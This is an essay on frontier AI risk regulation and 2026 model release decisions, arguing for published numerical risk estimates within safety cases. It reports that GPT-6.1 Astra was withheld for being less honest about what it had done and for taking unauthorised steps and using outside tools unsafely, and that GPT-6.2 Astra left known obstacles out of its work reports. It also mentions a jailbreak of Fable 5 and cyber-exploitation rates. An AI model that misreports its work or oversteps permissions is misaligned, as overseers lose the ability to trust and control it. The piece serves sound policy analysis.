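California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and developers choose their own thresholds and assessment methods.

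New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Applying the ban would have required deciding how large a risk is unreasonable. Under the amended law, companies must publish a framework, and each can decide that for itself.

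The European rules come closest to requiring a numerical risk estimate. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice of 2025 is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories model each risk by working out scenarios in which it leads to harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, but they may also use a score, a risk matrix or a description in words. They decide whether a risk is acceptable by using tiers defined mainly by capability.

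OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written for both the California law and the Code, shows how much discretion this leaves developers. OpenAI says it estimates the "severity and probability of harm" for cyberattacks, for loss of control, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It publishes the result as three tiers for each risk, which again describe what a model can do. The top tier for cyber repeats the Critical level of the older framework almost word for word. None of the tiers includes a number of attackers, a success rate for real attacks or a yearly loss, all of which SaferAI's method and Anterola and colleagues' comparison of release conditions require.

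The two OpenAI documents also define harm very differently. An incident that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's definition but far below what the *Preparedness Framework* counts as severe. A developer estimating the probability of "severe harm" would get a much lower figure for the same model under the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition.

California's approach may discourage companies from setting precise limits. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to make a strong argument than that it exceeded a published risk limit of 1 in 10,000. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic relabelled some of its commitments as goals to avoid violating the state laws.

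### The release decisions of 2026

Six decisions show which evidence counted in practice.

| Model | Decision | Who decided | Reason given | Missing number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected partners only | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Harm expected from general access |
| Claude Fable 5, June | General access, suspended after three days and later restored | Anthropic, then the US government | A jailbreak | Attacks that the jailbreak would add |
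| GPT-5.6, June | About 20 organisations first | OpenAI, at the government's request | Cybersecurity | Result needed to end the limited stage |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Release after a pause in internal work | OpenAI | Critical cyber capability, new controls | Chance that the controls fail |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No release | OpenAI | Deception and unauthorised steps | Highest acceptable rate of either |
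| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Release with tighter cyber limits | OpenAI | Stronger hacking ability | Net change in expected harm |

A developer can only use a release condition if it has the controls to enforce it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and reserved the version without its safeguards for trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic suspended both for everyone because, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

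The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* (2026) reports that the government issued the order because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models. In effect, Anthropic claimed that the marginal risk was close to zero, while the government acted because a safeguard had failed. An estimate of how many attacks the jailbreak would add could have shown whether they disagreed about the facts or only about the baseline. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a better system for detecting jailbreaks. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new safeguards also flag harmless coding requests more often.

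OpenAI first released the strongest GPT-5.6 model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming a "long-term default". The formal review was still being developed, so outsiders could not know which findings would end or prolong the limited release.

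On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra until it could meet stricter security controls, and later that month it announced that the model might be at the Critical level for cyber (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026)). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left the standard for those safeguards to be set later. The September release therefore depended on controls that the 2025 framework had not defined.

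The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI made the forecast by simulating deployment on internal traffic from its coding tool, Codex. This is the closest evidence to a failure rate in the six cases, because the number of simulated tasks is known. It can indicate how often a precursor to failure would occur in similar work, but not whether the remaining barriers would prevent a failure.

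In late September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that Mowshowitz quotes. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI measured these declines on tests, so it must have had rates for both models, but its public explanations contain neither the rates nor the limit that the model missed.

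**GPT-6.2 Astra.** That limit would have been useful seven weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to passages of the system card in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). This seems similar to the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have been much milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes those seven weeks as time for building stronger safeguards. But without a limit set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had improved or the standard had become looser.

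The published capability results are precise by comparison. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, against 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In tests by the security firm Irregular, 15 challenges with fully protected targets remained unsolved. If those 15 were a fair sample of such targets, the result would rule out only success rates above about 18 percent.

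If expected harm rises in proportion to the Chrome result, which is a crude assumption, OpenAI's safeguards would have to reduce the share of attackers who get full use of the model by 41 percent to keep harm at the level of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cyber requests and reserved a version with fewer refusals for a small approved group. It also adjusted the new model's refusals after early tests showed that it resisted jailbreaks less well. A risk estimate would address whether these changes add up to a 41 percent reduction.

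### A risk estimate inside a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case applies to deployment in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), deployment includes giving a system only to certain users or using it only for certain tasks, so a developer can write a separate case for each stage of a release.

Suppose a developer wants to show that three months of gated access carry less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and a fault tree and an event tree give an estimate of 1 in 100,000. That estimate is one piece of evidence, and the rest of the case has to justify it. The developer has to show that testers elicited as much capability from the model as attackers will, that the filter works against people who keep trying, and that the identity checks keep out most hostile applicants. It also has to show that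 it can notice misuse in time and that its list of scenarios omits no large source of risk.

All five claims have to be true, so the doubts about them accumulate. If the claims are independent, the developer can multiply its confidence in each, like the probabilities at an AND gate. Often nobody knows whether the claims are independent, and without that assumption the combined confidence can be anywhere from 1 minus the sum of the doubts up to the confidence in the weakest claim.

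| Claims, each with 95 percent confidence | Combined confidence if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| 5 | 77 percent | 75 to 95 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent | 50 to 95 percent |
| 20 | 36 percent | 0 to 95 percent |

A detailed case can therefore look weaker than a brief one. But the brief case may depend on claims it doesn't state, and leaving them out doesn't remove the doubt about them.

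This doubt can matter more than the estimate itself, as in Strigini's example of an argument that might be wrong. Let d be the probability that at least one claim is false, and suppose that the chance of harm would then be 1 in 100. The overall probability is

(1 − d) × 0.00001 + d × 0.01

If the developer has 95 percent confidence in each of five independent claims, the probability d that at least one is false is 23 percent. The revised risk estimate is then about 1 in 440, more than 200 times the original. To stay below the limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce d to 0.9 percent, which allows less than 0.2 percent doubt about each claim. Neither an expert panel nor a few attempts by skilled attackers can support that much confidence.

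The developer can instead make the stage smaller. If it cuts exposure to a tenth, and both chances of harm fall by the same factor, the case holds with d up to about 10 percent. Early stages can therefore go ahead on arguments that would be too weak for general access.

Backup arguments also help if they are independent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three claims that a developer might make about malicious users: they cannot get the dangerous help, monitoring will catch them in time, or the people with access will not misuse it. If any one of these claims would be enough, each has a 10 percent chance of being false, and the three are independent, the probability that all three are false is 1 in 1,000. If one mistake, such as misunderstanding who the attackers are, could undermine all three, that probability could be as high as 1 in 10.

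A case also has to include the conditions that could make it invalid. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". For a numerical estimate, these would include more users than planned, a new version of the model or a failure of the monitoring system.

### The dispute over mandatory estimates

The case for requiring numerical estimates is that they let people outside the company examine the assumptions. Lewis and colleagues could criticize the reactor study's control-rod calculation because the study showed how it arrived at 1 in a billion. A judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk gives critics no such calculation to examine. If regulators also fixed the definitions of harm and exposure, they could compare estimates across companies. If the estimates for two similar models differed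 a hundredfold, regulators could ask both developers for their evidence.

Opponents can reply that developers will choose inputs to get the answer they want. Changing one input is enough in the fault-tree example, where general access carried an estimated 1.3 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, above a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the analyst lowers the probability of weight theft from 0.01 to 0.007, the model meets the limit, and no existing record could prove that 0.007 is wrong.

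People can also trust a number more than the evidence justifies. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and the reactor study's summary compared reactor accidents with meteor strikes. The danger is greatest for biological attacks and loss of control, where a required figure would look as reliable as one for phishing but rest on almost no data.

Both objections are sound, but they also apply to verbal judgements. A company that can adjust a probability can adjust a verbal judgement such as "strong case" even more easily, and nobody would see which part had changed. In the example, anyone who could read the fault tree would notice that approval depends on the difference between 0.01 and 0.007, and could ask what supports it. Tuning the estimates is most effective when the inputs are secret and the limit decides the release automatically.

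A duty to publish risk estimates is therefore easier to defend than a rule that approves every model whose estimated risk is below a limit. The duty would have to cover the inputs, their ranges and the reasons any risk was left unquantified. Regulators could also block a release if the estimate exceeds the limit, but require a safety case before approving one whose estimate is below it.

Some inputs to a risk assessment, such as weaknesses in how a company protects its model weights, are too sensitive to publish, so an independent party would have to check them privately. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026, when it gave four outside organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, partly to meet a commitment under a voluntary accord with the White House. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), the four organisations will study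 alignment, monitoring and training. The tasks described do not include estimating the harm from a release, though people with that access could check many of the inputs.

Comparisons between companies would also need common units, which developers have not agreed on. OpenAI has proposed shared safety thresholds, and the first would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or the test for passing it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December.
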